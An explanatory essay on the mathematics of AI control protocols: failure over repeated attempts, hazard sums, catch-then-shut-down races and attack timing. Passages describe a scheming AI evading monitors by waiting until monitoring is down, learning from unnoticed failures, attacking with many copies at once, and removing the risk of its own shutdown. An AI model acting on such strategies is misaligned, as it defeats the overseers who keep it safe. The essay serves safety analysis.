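# Repeated attempts and the eventual failure of AI control protocols

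## What repeated attempts mean for keeping an AI under control

An AI control protocol is a set of rules and safeguards for using an AI without trusting it, meant to stop the AI from causing serious harm even if it tries. A typical protocol uses a program to inspect what the AI does, limits what the AI can access, and has people review anything that looks suspicious. Any single attempt may have very little chance of getting past the safeguards. But an AI in wide use can have millions of opportunities to try, and it isn't obvious whether repetition on that scale helps the AI or the people trying to contain it.

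The word "control" comes from engineering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) explains that it usually means regulating a running system so that it behaves as its operators want despite disturbances and uncertainty. A thermostat, for example, regulates a room's temperature despite disturbances such as an open window. The control research that matters here deals with the possibility that a highly capable AI might deliberately work against the mechanisms that hold it.

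People would use a system that might do this mostly because nobody can yet check whether it would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an AI misaligned when it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, and describes two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at finding correct answers. Second, the AI may draw the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, so its behaviour during training would not have shown that it had learned to go to the place rather than to the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

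Looking inside the model does not settle the matter either, because methods for explaining how a model arrives at its outputs remain unreliable. More testing does not settle it by itself. Casper and Mindermann warn that models can now often detect when they are being tested, and such a model could behave well just for the test.

A control protocol is a way to use an AI without knowing whether it would try to cause harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a robber and a diamond. One could argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant, does not steal, or is in jail. Control corresponds to the jail, and the argument for it does not depend on the robber's character. It makes the deliberately harsh assumption that some of the AI systems, and some of their users, will follow the best strategy they have for causing a catastrophe. A red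 team, a group that deliberately attacks the safeguards, then looks for such strategies and tries to show that none of them works.

Control measures have weak points of their own. Anyone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without safeguards. If one AI model monitors another, someone still has to justify trusting the monitor. Clymer and colleagues warn that an AI with superhuman abilities could find ways to evade controls that no red team had thought of.

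### The terms

An *attempt* is one occasion on which an AI's action could defeat the safeguards. It ends in a *success* if the harm occurs, a *catch* if the safeguards detect it, or a *silent failure* if it comes to nothing and nobody notices. The protocol fails if and only if an attempt succeeds. *Exposure* is the number of attempts, or the length of time, over which the protocol could fail.

A *monitor* is a person, program or model that inspects an AI's actions and can raise an alarm. Its *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions it fails to flag, so a monitor that flags 95 of 100 harmful actions has a miss rate of 5%. Nearly all of the most advanced AI systems have some kind of monitoring, with varying rigour, but Casper and Mindermann describe monitors as imperfect and vulnerable to deliberate attack. Bengio and colleagues go further, saying that no combination of safeguards is perfectly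 reliable. We therefore shouldn't assume that any real monitor has a miss rate of zero.

The *hazard* is the chance that the protocol fails at the next attempt, given that it has not failed yet. Two attempts are *statistically independent* if knowing the outcome of one does not change the odds for the other. Rolls of a die are independent, but two tries at a lock with the same key are not, because a key that does not turn the first time will probably not turn the second time.

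### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose that the hazard is the same at every attempt, some number *p*, and that the attempts are independent. The protocol survives the first attempt with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that several independent events all happen is the product of their separate chances, so the protocol survives two attempts with probability (1 − *p*)², and *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Either it survives all of them or it fails at least once, and these two chances must add up to one. Therefore:

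chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a protocol fails on average once in a million attempts, the chance that it survives a million attempts is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 63%.

A one-in-a-million chance of failure, repeated over a million attempts, gives a 63% chance of at least one failure, which is lower than many people expect. Such runs average one failure, but about 37% contain none, another 37% contain exactly one, and the remaining 26% contain two or more. When *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product of *p* and *n*, because the chance of no failures, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is then very close to *e*⁻ⁿᵖ, where *e* is about 2.718. A chance of one in a thousand over a thousand attempts therefore also gives 63%.

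With *p* held at one in a million, the risk grows with exposure like this:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

For roughly the first hundred thousand attempts, the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts. After that it grows more slowly, since a probability can't go above one.

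A developer can also start with an acceptable total risk and calculate how much risk each attempt may carry. Clymer and colleagues suggest, as an example of an acceptable limit, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the whole period for which a system has permission to operate. If that period contains a million independent attempts, each may carry a chance of only about one in a billion, or about one in a trillion if there are a billion attempts.

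Some industries do work with numbers of this kind. Casper and Mindermann give jet engines and nuclear reactors as examples, but they judge that existing methods cannot yet give similarly strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems will behave. The *p* in such a calculation is therefore usually an assumption, and the arithmetic shows what would follow if it were right.

### Tests in the thousands, use in the billions

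A developer can't test a system as often as the world will use it, so a small *p* may not show up before release. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, notes that an evaluation may cover thousands of examples of a model's behaviour, while the same model may process billions of queries a day once it is in use. A way of tricking the model could fail in thousands of trials and then succeed on about the millionth.

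The formula shows that a test of ordinary size would probably miss a rare dangerous behaviour. If the behaviour occurs independently in one case out of a million, a test of 5,000 cases has about a 0.5% chance of containing even one example.

People were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, or roughly 29,000 a second, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that rate, an event that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users who stay active send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

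These message counts are best read as a generous upper limit on the number of attempts. The great majority of requests for recipes or help with an email give an AI no opening to do serious harm, whatever its goals. An AI agent working inside a company's computer systems handles far fewer requests, but a larger share of them may offer such an opening. Even if only one message in a thousand were a real attempt, the 2.5 billion messages sent in a day would contain 2.5 million attempts.

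Other industries face the same gap. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a brake cable that snaps too rarely to fail in testing, but often enough that one will eventually snap after the manufacturer has sold many cars. Engineers respond by giving each wheel its own brakes, so the driver can still stop unless all the brakes fail at once. A developer can likewise use several monitors to watch one AI, but how much this helps depends on whether the monitors fail independently.

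### Two opposed intuitions

This arithmetic has led to two opposite conclusions, both long familiar in computer security. The security specialist Richard Bejtlich compared them in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009). The defender's dilemma is that an intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise a whole enterprise, while the intruder's dilemma is that the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder's presence to start responding.

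Applied to AI, the defender's dilemma means that containment must hold against every attempt, because the AI needs to succeed only once. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that a failure that must never happen has to be avoided on the first try and on every later one. If humanity cannot recover from the failure, nobody can learn from it. On this view, the 63% is a warning that the protocol will eventually fail, and only the timing is uncertain.

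Carlsmith gives reasons to be less alarmed by this. Every sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the bottle could contain deadly poison, but people drink anyway because poison is extremely unlikely. The need to succeed every time is frightening only when *p* multiplied by *n* is not small. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time. The moon landing worked because engineers could practise in realistic settings where less was at stake. The worry particular to AI is that such practice may mislead if an AI behaves differently when the stakes are low.

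In the intruder's dilemma, the same formula works against the AI, with *p* now the chance that an attempt is caught. A scheming AI, one that pursues its own goals while hiding them from its overseers, must avoid detection every time, while its monitors need to catch it only once. If catches are independent, even a poor monitor that misses 90% of harmful actions leaves the AI only a 12% chance of getting through 20 of them undetected, and about a 0.5% chance of getting through 50. Bejtlich observes that discovery becomes more likely as an intrusion spreads to more systems, so the biggest incidents are the ones people are most likely to notice. But he adds that defenders need enough visibility into their own systems to find the signs, and that security teams often do not control how much they get.

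According to Bejtlich's TaoSecurity blog post *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), intruders generally cannot hide perfectly forever, but they are harder to detect the shorter they stay and the less data they take. Bejtlich counts both as good for the defence, because a short stay and a small theft do less damage. That is reasonable for stolen data, but less reassuring if an AI could do irreversible harm in one short act, since it would not need to stay.

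### What decides between them

Both intuitions are arithmetically correct, and each describes some situations well. Which one fits a given case depends on what ends the contest, the shape of the tail, correlation, and change over time.

Each intuition treats one event as final. If a success is irreversible and a catch is only logged, the AI can keep trying and the defender's dilemma applies in full. If the operators shut the AI down at the first catch, which comes first depends on how likely a success is compared with a catch. Carlsmith points out that operators can also learn from catching an AI in the act. An attempt that fails unnoticed doesn't stop the AI or give the operators anything to learn from.

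A single *p* treats all attempts as equally dangerous, which they almost certainly are not. Clymer and colleagues worry about rare combinations of inputs that make a system "go haywire". Such inputs belong to the *tail*, the part of a probability distribution that holds its rare, extreme values. A modest test predicts behavior in use fairly well if the worst input in a million is only slightly worse than the worst in a thousand, but if it is vastly worse, a test without failures gives little assurance.

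Attempts or safeguards are correlated when they fail together more often than they would if they were independent, for example because an AI has found one trick that fools every monitor. Both sides multiply probabilities as if the failures were independent, so correlation makes both calculations unreliable.

The hazard can also change over time. Operators lower it if they fix a weakness each time they catch an attempt, while a more capable model under the same safeguards may raise it. A value of *p* that was right for the first attempt could therefore be badly wrong by the millionth.

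## Whether a small chance of failure must become a certainty

With a fixed hazard, enough attempts will bring the chance of at least one failure as close to 100% as anyone cares to name. It is tempting to conclude that any plan to contain a dangerous AI must fail sooner or later. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Every safeguard has some positive chance of failing at each attempt.
2. The attempts never end.
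3. The chance of failure does not shrink fast enough to make up for this.
4. One failure is irreversible.

If all four premises are true, an irreversible failure is certain eventually. The conclusion does not follow without the premise about shrinking, which is easy to overlook. A single failure matters so much because it is irreversible. If people could recover from failures, they would mainly ask how often one happens and how much harm it does, as they do with car crashes.

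### How fast the hazard has to fall

Let *h*ₜ be the hazard for the whole of year *t*, rather than for a single attempt. The chance of surviving the first *n* years is the product

(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ)

The years need not be independent, because each hazard is the chance of failure given that the protocol has survived so far. If every hazard is below 100%, the product approaches a limit above zero as *n* grows if and only if the hazards have a finite sum.

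Each factor 1 − *h* is at most *e*⁻ʰ, so their product, the chance of survival, is at most *e* to the power of minus the sum of the hazards. If that sum grows without limit, the chance of survival goes to zero. If the sum is finite, the hazards eventually stay below one half, and from there on each factor is at least *e*⁻²ʰ. The product of these later factors is then at least *e* to the power of minus twice a finite number, which is above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the same condition for the survival of civilisation, with an integral over time in place of the sum.

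Suppose the hazard is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that. The hazards add up to 2%, so the protocol has about a 98% chance of surviving forever. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) measures such cases in "years at risk", the number of years at the first year's risk that would be as dangerous as the whole infinite future. In this example, the number is about two.

Now suppose the hazard falls as 1%/*t*, so that it is 1% in the first year, 0.5% in the second and 0.1% in the tenth. The hazard tends to zero, but failure is still certain eventually, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on grows without limit. Even so, the protocol has about an 87% chance of surviving a million years, and the chance of failure would take about 10³⁰ years to reach one half.

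| Yearly hazard | Survives 100 years | 1,000 years | 1,000,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1%/*t* | 95% | 93% | 87% | 0 |
| 1%/*t*¹·¹ | 96% | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 1%, halving each year | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The two middle rows are nearly identical for a million years, yet one ends in certain failure and the other has a 90% chance of never failing. So even if failure is certain in the limit, we can infer very little from that about any period people care about. A constant 1% chance of failure, however, makes failure very likely within a few centuries.

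Making the hazards fall fast enough may take surprisingly little. Eubanks imagines someone who keeps data on hard drives that each have a 50% chance of failing within a year, adds one drive a year, and replaces those that fail. If the drives fail independently, the data have about a 29% chance of surviving forever, and most of the danger comes in the first few years. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) prove in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* that the number of copies can grow much more slowly, with the logarithm of time.

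The same mathematics applies to a set of safeguards that must all fail before an AI can do harm. If each has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, then adding one every time the protocol's age grows fivefold, or eight in the first million years, is enough to keep eventual failure from being certain. Adding one every time the age grows tenfold is too slow, because the yearly chance that they all fail then falls roughly as 1/*t*.

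The argument is weakest in assuming that copies fail independently. Eubanks notes that with any constant yearly chance of an event that destroys every copy at once, such as a comet impact, the chance of survival again falls to zero in the limit. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such shared risks to dominate in practice. Also, backed-up data survive if one copy does, but if a single escaped AI could do irreversible harm, running more copies of it increases the risk.

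### Doubt about a flaw is not a repeated chance

A safeguard's 1% chance of failing may apply only once or recur with every attempt, and it accumulates only if it recurs. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a locksmith secretly kept a copy of a key. The locksmith either has the copy or doesn't, so the chance that the copy lets a thief in is at most 1%, whether over one night or 500. Now suppose there is a 1% chance each night, independently, that the guard falls asleep. Over 500 nights, the chance that the guard falls asleep at least once is above 99%.

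Suppose nobody knows *p*, the chance that a protocol fails at each attempt, but it is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a billion. Over a million attempts, the protocol will almost certainly fail in the first case and almost certainly survive in the second, so its overall chance of survival is about 50%. Putting the average value of *p* into the formula would instead give a chance of practically zero. If *p* might be exactly zero, the chance of survival approaches the probability that it is zero as the attempts continue, because a protocol with any positive *p* eventually fails.

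In software engineering, the chance that a program has no faults is called its "probability of perfection". Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, write the chance that a program survives a given number of runs as the probability of perfection plus the chance that the program has faults but none of them causes a failure in those runs. Only the chance of having faults without failing shrinks as the runs accumulate, so the chance of survival never falls below the probability of perfection.

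Suppose a protocol has a 10% chance of being flawless, and otherwise has a constant 1% chance of failing each year. Its chance of survival is about 43% after a century and levels off at about 10% by a thousand years. The overall chance of failure in the first year is 0.9%, and if that risk stayed constant, the chance of surviving a thousand years would be only about 0.01%. But the longer the protocol lasts, the more likely it is to be flawless, so its chance of failing each year, given that it has survived so far, falls. It falls fast enough for the sum of these yearly chances to be finite, which agrees with the finite-sum condition.

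Bertolino and Strigini consider a critical system on a type of airliner that makes 3.6 million flights over its lifetime. Even if the system's rate of dangerous failure is only one in ten million flights, the chance that no such failure ever happens is only about 70%. If engineers could instead justify 90% confidence that the system has no dangerous fault at all, that chance would be at least 90%, however many flights there were.

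Confidence that a program will never fail is hard to justify. Bertolino and Strigini find it plausible for very simple programs that engineers have checked thoroughly, or for one specific kind of failure that a formal proof rules out. They think that telephone switching software and word processors have a negligible chance of being free of defects. Even a correct proof covers only the abstract code, and the physical computer may still malfunction. As a warning, they cite the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which had a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission.

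A whole control protocol, with its human reviewers and imperfect monitors, looks much more like the word processor. A claim of perfection makes more sense for one small part of the protocol, such as a simple mechanism that cuts off a connection.

### The perpetual safety machine

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can indefinitely control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compares the task to building a "perpetual safety machine", by analogy with a perpetual motion machine. The safeguards would have to hold while the AI kept learning, modifying itself and meeting malicious people. He accepts that defenders can keep up for a while, but he thinks the gap in intelligence eventually becomes too big, and an attacker needs only one weakness. Someone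 whose account is hacked can get a new password, but there would be no second chance after an existential catastrophe. Developers would therefore have to write the most complex software ever without a single bug and keep it bug-free for a century or more.

Yampolskiy (2022) states the scope of the claim more explicitly in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*. He analyses only the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and leaves the easier cases for later work. He grants that people can fully verify and control a program that plays tic-tac-toe, but holds that for existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety".

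That last claim seems wrong. A 1% chance of extinction is far better than a 50% chance, even though neither is safe.

The comparison with perpetual motion also has problems. The laws of thermodynamics rule out a perpetual motion machine however skilful its builder, but no known law prevents hazards from having a finite sum. Thermodynamics also allows a machine to keep running if it gets energy from outside. A clock can run for centuries if somebody keeps winding it, and a control protocol likewise has people who can keep repairing it. Yampolskiy would presumably answer that the AI will outgrow the people doing the repairs. That may well be true of an AI that improves itself without limit, but it is a forecast about capabilities and needs its own evidence, which the analogy doesn't provide.

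The same caution applies to his widely quoted estimate that the chance of extinction from AI is above 99%. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he explains that the number expresses a general claim of impossibility, much as someone might give zero odds to a perpetual motion machine. It isn't a measured rate that can be put into a survival formula. In the same interview, he treats the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as confirmation of his 2012 prediction that AI would escape from any confinement. The break-in shows that those safeguards had a serious weakness, but it doesn't rule out later safeguards whose hazard falls fast enough to keep eventual failure from being certain.

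### Whether computability theory rules out containment

Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, as saying that "impossible" can mean either that somebody has a mathematical proof from stated axioms or just "I can't see any way to do that". *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) offers a proof.

Alfonseca and colleagues build on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. A checker that could always tell whether a program will harm people would solve this problem. Someone could give it a program that first runs another program in isolation and then does something harmful. This combined program harms people if and only if the other program stops, so the checker could determine whether any program stops.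 Since Turing showed that this is impossible, no such checker can exist. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that no algorithm can guarantee its containment.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers need to check particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Developers could also design a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but argue that developers can build AIs that are guaranteed to be aligned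 by using operations already proved to be aligned. They would also require the AI to stop after a finite number of steps.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal checks work for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and climate change. This worry is reasonable, but it is a claim about usefulness that the theorem doesn't establish.

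Alfonseca and colleagues also require a containment strategy to stop the harmful programs and let all the others run, but a control protocol doesn't have to let every harmless program run. A more cautious checker could block everything it cannot prove harmless. It would stop every harmful program, but also many harmless ones. The theorem doesn't rule out such a checker, although one that blocked nearly everything would leave little reason to build the AI.

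Their practical conclusion is milder than their title. They write that, at best, people will have to live with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. That supports the premise that every safeguard can fail, but not the premise that the hazard falls too slowly. If developers can make the error rate as small as they like, the theorem doesn't rule out reducing it each year, fast enough for the yearly hazards to have a finite sum. Whether developers could do so is a practical question, and CSER concedes that complex programs may have consequences that nobody foresees.

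### Whether control has to last forever

The premise that the attempts never end is also open to doubt. Developers may need a control protocol only until they can verify what an AI is trying to do, or until they retire it. Over a limited period, even a constant yearly risk of failure can be tolerable. A yearly risk of 1% adds up to about 10% over ten years, and a yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to about 1%. In the 2026 interview, Yampolskiy says as a criticism that containment "buys you time", but that time is worth having if people use it well.

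Longer horizons are demanding but not hopeless. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, looks a few thousand years ahead and argues that overseeing arbitrarily powerful AIs would require arbitrarily reliable safety mechanisms. A 90% chance of getting through 3,000 years would require a constant risk of no more than about one in 28,000 a year. Nobody knows how to demonstrate that a very powerful AI meets that limit, but the limit is much less strict than perfection.

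A limited period of control needs an end, and someone has to explain why what follows will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the hope that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk falls towards zero. They cite the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted this hope without defending it. The hope that control will be temporary deserves the same scrutiny.

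In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, a civilisation that stops developing technology keeps its present hazard forever, which makes catastrophe certain. In a revised version (2025), they stress that earlier models treated stagnation as perfectly safe, which is false if any risky technology already exists. By the same reasoning, a freeze on AI development might stop the hazard from rising, but the AIs already in use could keep making attempts against the same safeguards.

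### Whether delaying a failure makes it worse

If failure were certain, safeguards might do harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2024), imagine a rock climber who is sure to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall but will let her climb higher, so she will fall farther, and a kind bystander should refuse. They apply the same reasoning to AI. If a serious safety failure is certain, a more powerful AI does more damage when it fails, and safety measures delay the first failure until the AI is more powerful, then the measures make things worse and people should not take them. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, an apparently sound argument for a very implausible conclusion, but they find it hard to refute.

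The easiest premise to deny is that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability. They add that causing damage requires none of the great precision that safety does, and that even if safety and danger grow equally fast, chance fluctuations will sometimes put danger ahead.

A cap on reliability matters because it could keep the hazard above some fixed positive level, making its sum over endless attempts infinite. But a cap on each reviewer's reliability does not necessarily cap the whole system's. If additional reviewers made independent mistakes, the chance that all of them were wrong could keep falling. The whole system's reliability is capped only if all reviewers share some mistakes.

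Even if failure is certain, it matters when it comes. With a hazard of 1%/*t*, failure is certain but will probably not come for a million years. It would be strange to give up that time for a smaller disaster now. Cappelen and colleagues consider the benefits people might enjoy before the final failure, but regard any such calculation as highly speculative. They also discuss the hope that a grave first failure would persuade humanity to stop building such systems forever, while a mild one would not. They call this hope somewhat naive, but admit that they have no decisive answer to it.

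The climber may also need only to reach a ledge ten feet up. Chalk might then be exactly what she needs, and a control protocol used for a limited period could help in the same way. Cappelen and colleagues also concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, since they make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down. Limits on what an AI can access resemble handles because they can both stop an attempt from succeeding and reduce the damage if one does.

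If a control protocol gives developers the confidence to use a more powerful AI than they would otherwise have used, the fair comparison is between that AI with the safeguards and the weaker one without them. The more powerful AI could be riskier even with the safeguards.

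## When an AI needs one success before it is caught

In the survival formulas, attempts continue until one succeeds, regardless of what the operators notice. If the operators shut the AI down the first time they catch it, it may never get the million attempts that make a one-in-a-million event likely.

### The race between a success and a catch

Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *c* the chance that it is caught. The chance that it fails without being caught (a silent failure) is 1 − *s* − *c*. Suppose for now that these chances never change, that attempts are independent and come one at a time, and that they stop after the first success or catch.

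To win at exactly the third attempt, the AI must fail silently twice and then succeed, which has probability (1 − *s* − *c*)²*s*. Adding up the chances of winning at the first attempt, the second, the third and so on gives

*s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)*s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)²*s* + …

Each term is the one before it multiplied by 1 − *s* − *c*. A series of this kind adds up to its first term divided by one minus the multiplier, and one minus the multiplier is *s* + *c*. Therefore:

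chance that a success comes first = *s*/(*s* + *c*)

If the AI gets at most *n* attempts, the sum stops after *n* terms:

chance of a success first, within *n* attempts = *s*/(*s* + *c*) × [1 − (1 − *s* − *c*)ⁿ]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the contest ends within *n* attempts, and the ratio is the chance that the AI wins a contest that has ended.

Silent failures don't affect the long-run ratio because they only postpone the result. Craps works the same way. A player who needs to roll a 4 before a 7 has three ways to make the 4 and six ways to make the 7, and rolls again on any other total, so the player wins one time in three. Likewise, an AI with a 0.1% chance of success and a 5% chance of being caught on each attempt is as likely to succeed before it is caught as one with chances of 1% and 50%. The first case takes about twenty attempts on average to end, and the second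 takes about two.

With *s* = 0.1% and *c* = 5%, the AI wins about 2% of the time. The difference from an AI that can carry on after every catch is enormous:

| Attempts available | AI succeeds if catches change nothing | AI succeeds if the first catch ends the contest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 2.0% |

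After a hundred attempts or so, extra exposure adds almost nothing, because the contest is nearly always over by then.

### How many catches the operators allow

Suppose the operators shut the AI down only at the *k*th catch. Leaving out the silent failures, each remaining attempt is a catch with probability *c*/(*s* + *c*). The operators win only if the first *k* of these are all catches, so:

chance of a success before the *k*th catch = 1 − (*c*/(*s* + *c*))ᵏ

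In the example, the AI's chance of succeeding before it is stopped is 2% if one catch stops it, 18% if ten are needed, 45% if thirty are needed and 86% if a hundred are needed. The formula is the same as for the probability of at least one failure over repeated attempts, with the number of catches needed in place of the number of attempts.

As long as *s* stays at 0.1%, shutting the AI down at the first catch reduces the risk more than any improvement in detection. With the old monitor, a shutdown at the first catch leaves the AI about a 2% chance of success. If the operators instead wait until the thirtieth catch but use a monitor ten times as good, which raises *c* from 5% to 50%, the AI's chance falls from 45% to about 6%. Even if the monitor caught every attempt that didn't succeed, waiting until the thirtieth catch would leave a 3% chance. A better monitor may also stop some attempts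 that would have succeeded, which would lower *s* and reduce the risk further.

Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* calls the strict response the "catch-then-shut-down plan". It says that developers could plausibly adopt the plan, but that some readers will think it asks absurdly little of them. The plan may be harder to follow than it sounds, because a catch can look like an ordinary bug and a company may depend on the model it would have to switch off. Operators who fix a weakness after each catch are safer than the formula suggests, since it assumes that every attempt faces the same safeguards.

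### Where the ratio can mislead

Clymer and colleagues give the same ratio in their guide to arguing that an AI system is safe. They reject 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ as a model of separate AI systems acting alone, partly because developers may see failed attempts and react. To keep the calculation simple, they consider a developer who withdraws all its AI systems after one clear and competent attempt and redeploys them only after a new safety review. They admit this policy is fairly extreme. A real developer might withdraw only some systems, or spend more on monitoring.

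The ratio also assumes that the AI will try. To get the total risk, Clymer and colleagues multiply this ratio by the chance of at least one competent attempt while the systems are in use. If that chance were 10%, the 2% in the example would become 0.2%. To estimate *s* and *c*, they would have the red team build test tasks that imitate the AI's best strategies, then count how often the AI succeeds and how often the safeguards catch it.

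Their main objection is that the attempts are not independent. An AI that fails without being noticed may learn something about the safeguards and do better next time, so silent failures can affect its overall chance of success. Suppose the AI learns enough from one silent failure to raise its chance of success per attempt from 0.1% to 1%, while its chance of being caught stays at 5%. About 95% of first attempts fail silently, so the AI usually gets to use what it learned, and its overall chance of succeeding before it is caught rises from 2% to about 16%.

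Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing for this by giving the AI a conservative number of failed practice attempts before measuring its chance of success. That seems sensible, but the number may have to be large. In the original example, the AI fails silently about 19 times on average before the contest ends, and one contest in twenty lasts more than 57 attempts. A test with three practice attempts would be weak evidence of what the AI could do after fifty.

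The ratio can also understate the risk when attempts happen at once or continue after the first catch. Clymer and colleagues describe a "blitzkrieg", in which many AI systems attack at the same time so that at least one might succeed before the developer can respond. A slow shutdown has a similar effect. If other copies of the AI make 100 more attempts between the first catch and the shutdown, the chance of a success rises from 2% to about 11%, assuming the copies succeed or fail independently. With 1,000 more attempts, it is about 64%. For a fast AI with many copies, an hour spent interpreting a catch could matter more than the quality of the monitor.

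### An AI that chooses its moment

We have assumed so far that every attempt has the same chance of success, as if the AI attacked at random times. A scheming AI would more likely wait for a good opportunity. Clymer and colleagues compare such an AI to a criminal who obeys the law while under investigation.

An AI might have 1,000 opportunities to attack, with a 0.01% chance of success in 999 of them and a 50% chance in one, perhaps because the monitor is down for repairs. The average chance is about 0.06%. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being caught, putting that average into the ratio gives the AI roughly a 1% chance of winning. But an AI that recognises the good opportunity and ignores the others wins half the time. Until it attacks, the operators' records show no attempts, just as they would if the AI were harmless.

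*The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) analyses a similar problem from the perspective of military planners who hold a hidden resource, such as a double agent or a cracked code. Using the resource risks revealing it, so they have to decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important. Axelrod warns that leaders may be overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes get large. An opponent with a hidden resource has good reason to behave predictably until then.

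Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, apply the idea to secret ways of breaking into computer systems. They call the chance that a resource is still usable in the next period its "stealth" (*S*) if the owner uses it now, and its "persistence" (*P*) if the owner holds it back. The owner waits until the stakes reach some threshold. Let *q* be the chance that they do so in a given period, *G* the average stakes when they do, and *w* the value today of a gain worth one unit next period. The resource is then worth

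*qG* / [1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)]

and the best threshold is the one that makes this as large as possible.

In Axelrod and Iliev's example, a die roll sets the stakes each year from 1 to 6, *w* is 0.9, and each use halves the chance that the resource lasts another year. If persistence is only 10%, the owner should use the resource at once, even for a stake of 1. If persistence is 100%, the owner should wait for a stake of at least 4. If the six possible stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner should wait for at least 16 under the same formula. Waiting is therefore better when stealth is low, persistence is high and a few rare occasions matter far more than the rest.

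All three conditions could hold for a scheming AI that has noticed a weakness in its safeguards. If operators shut the AI down at the first catch, any attempt that might fail has very low stealth. This policy cuts the AI's chance from 45% to 2% in the simple race, but it therefore also gives a patient AI more reason to wait. Tolerating catches for that reason would still be a mistake, but operators shouldn't take the resulting lack of catches as proof that the policy has worked.

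Operators can more easily turn persistence to their advantage. If they change the safeguards often or replace the model every few months, a weakness the AI is saving may disappear before it can be used. Axelrod and Iliev think a similar risk helps explain the use of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Stuxnet relied on four unknown software flaws, any of which someone might have found and fixed, so the attackers had reason to use it soon. The case fits the model, but Axelrod and Iliev judged the stakes and persistence after the fact, so it is more an illustration of the model than a test.

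Axelrod also notes in the 1979 article that negotiators can sometimes divide a treaty into stages with roughly equal stakes, so that neither side ever has an especially good moment to break it. Similarly, a developer could try to avoid rare occasions when an AI has much wider access or much weaker monitoring than usual.

Waiting has drawbacks for the AI too. It may misjudge an opportunity, or act on one that the operators set up as a test. It may also expect to lose its chance when a successor replaces it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) concludes from a simplified model that a misaligned agent's best policy will almost always be to remove the risk of shutdown "at some point". It only conjectures that this holds for real AIs, which might have to act covertly over time. Even if the conjecture is right, "at some point" could come after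 a very long period of good behaviour.

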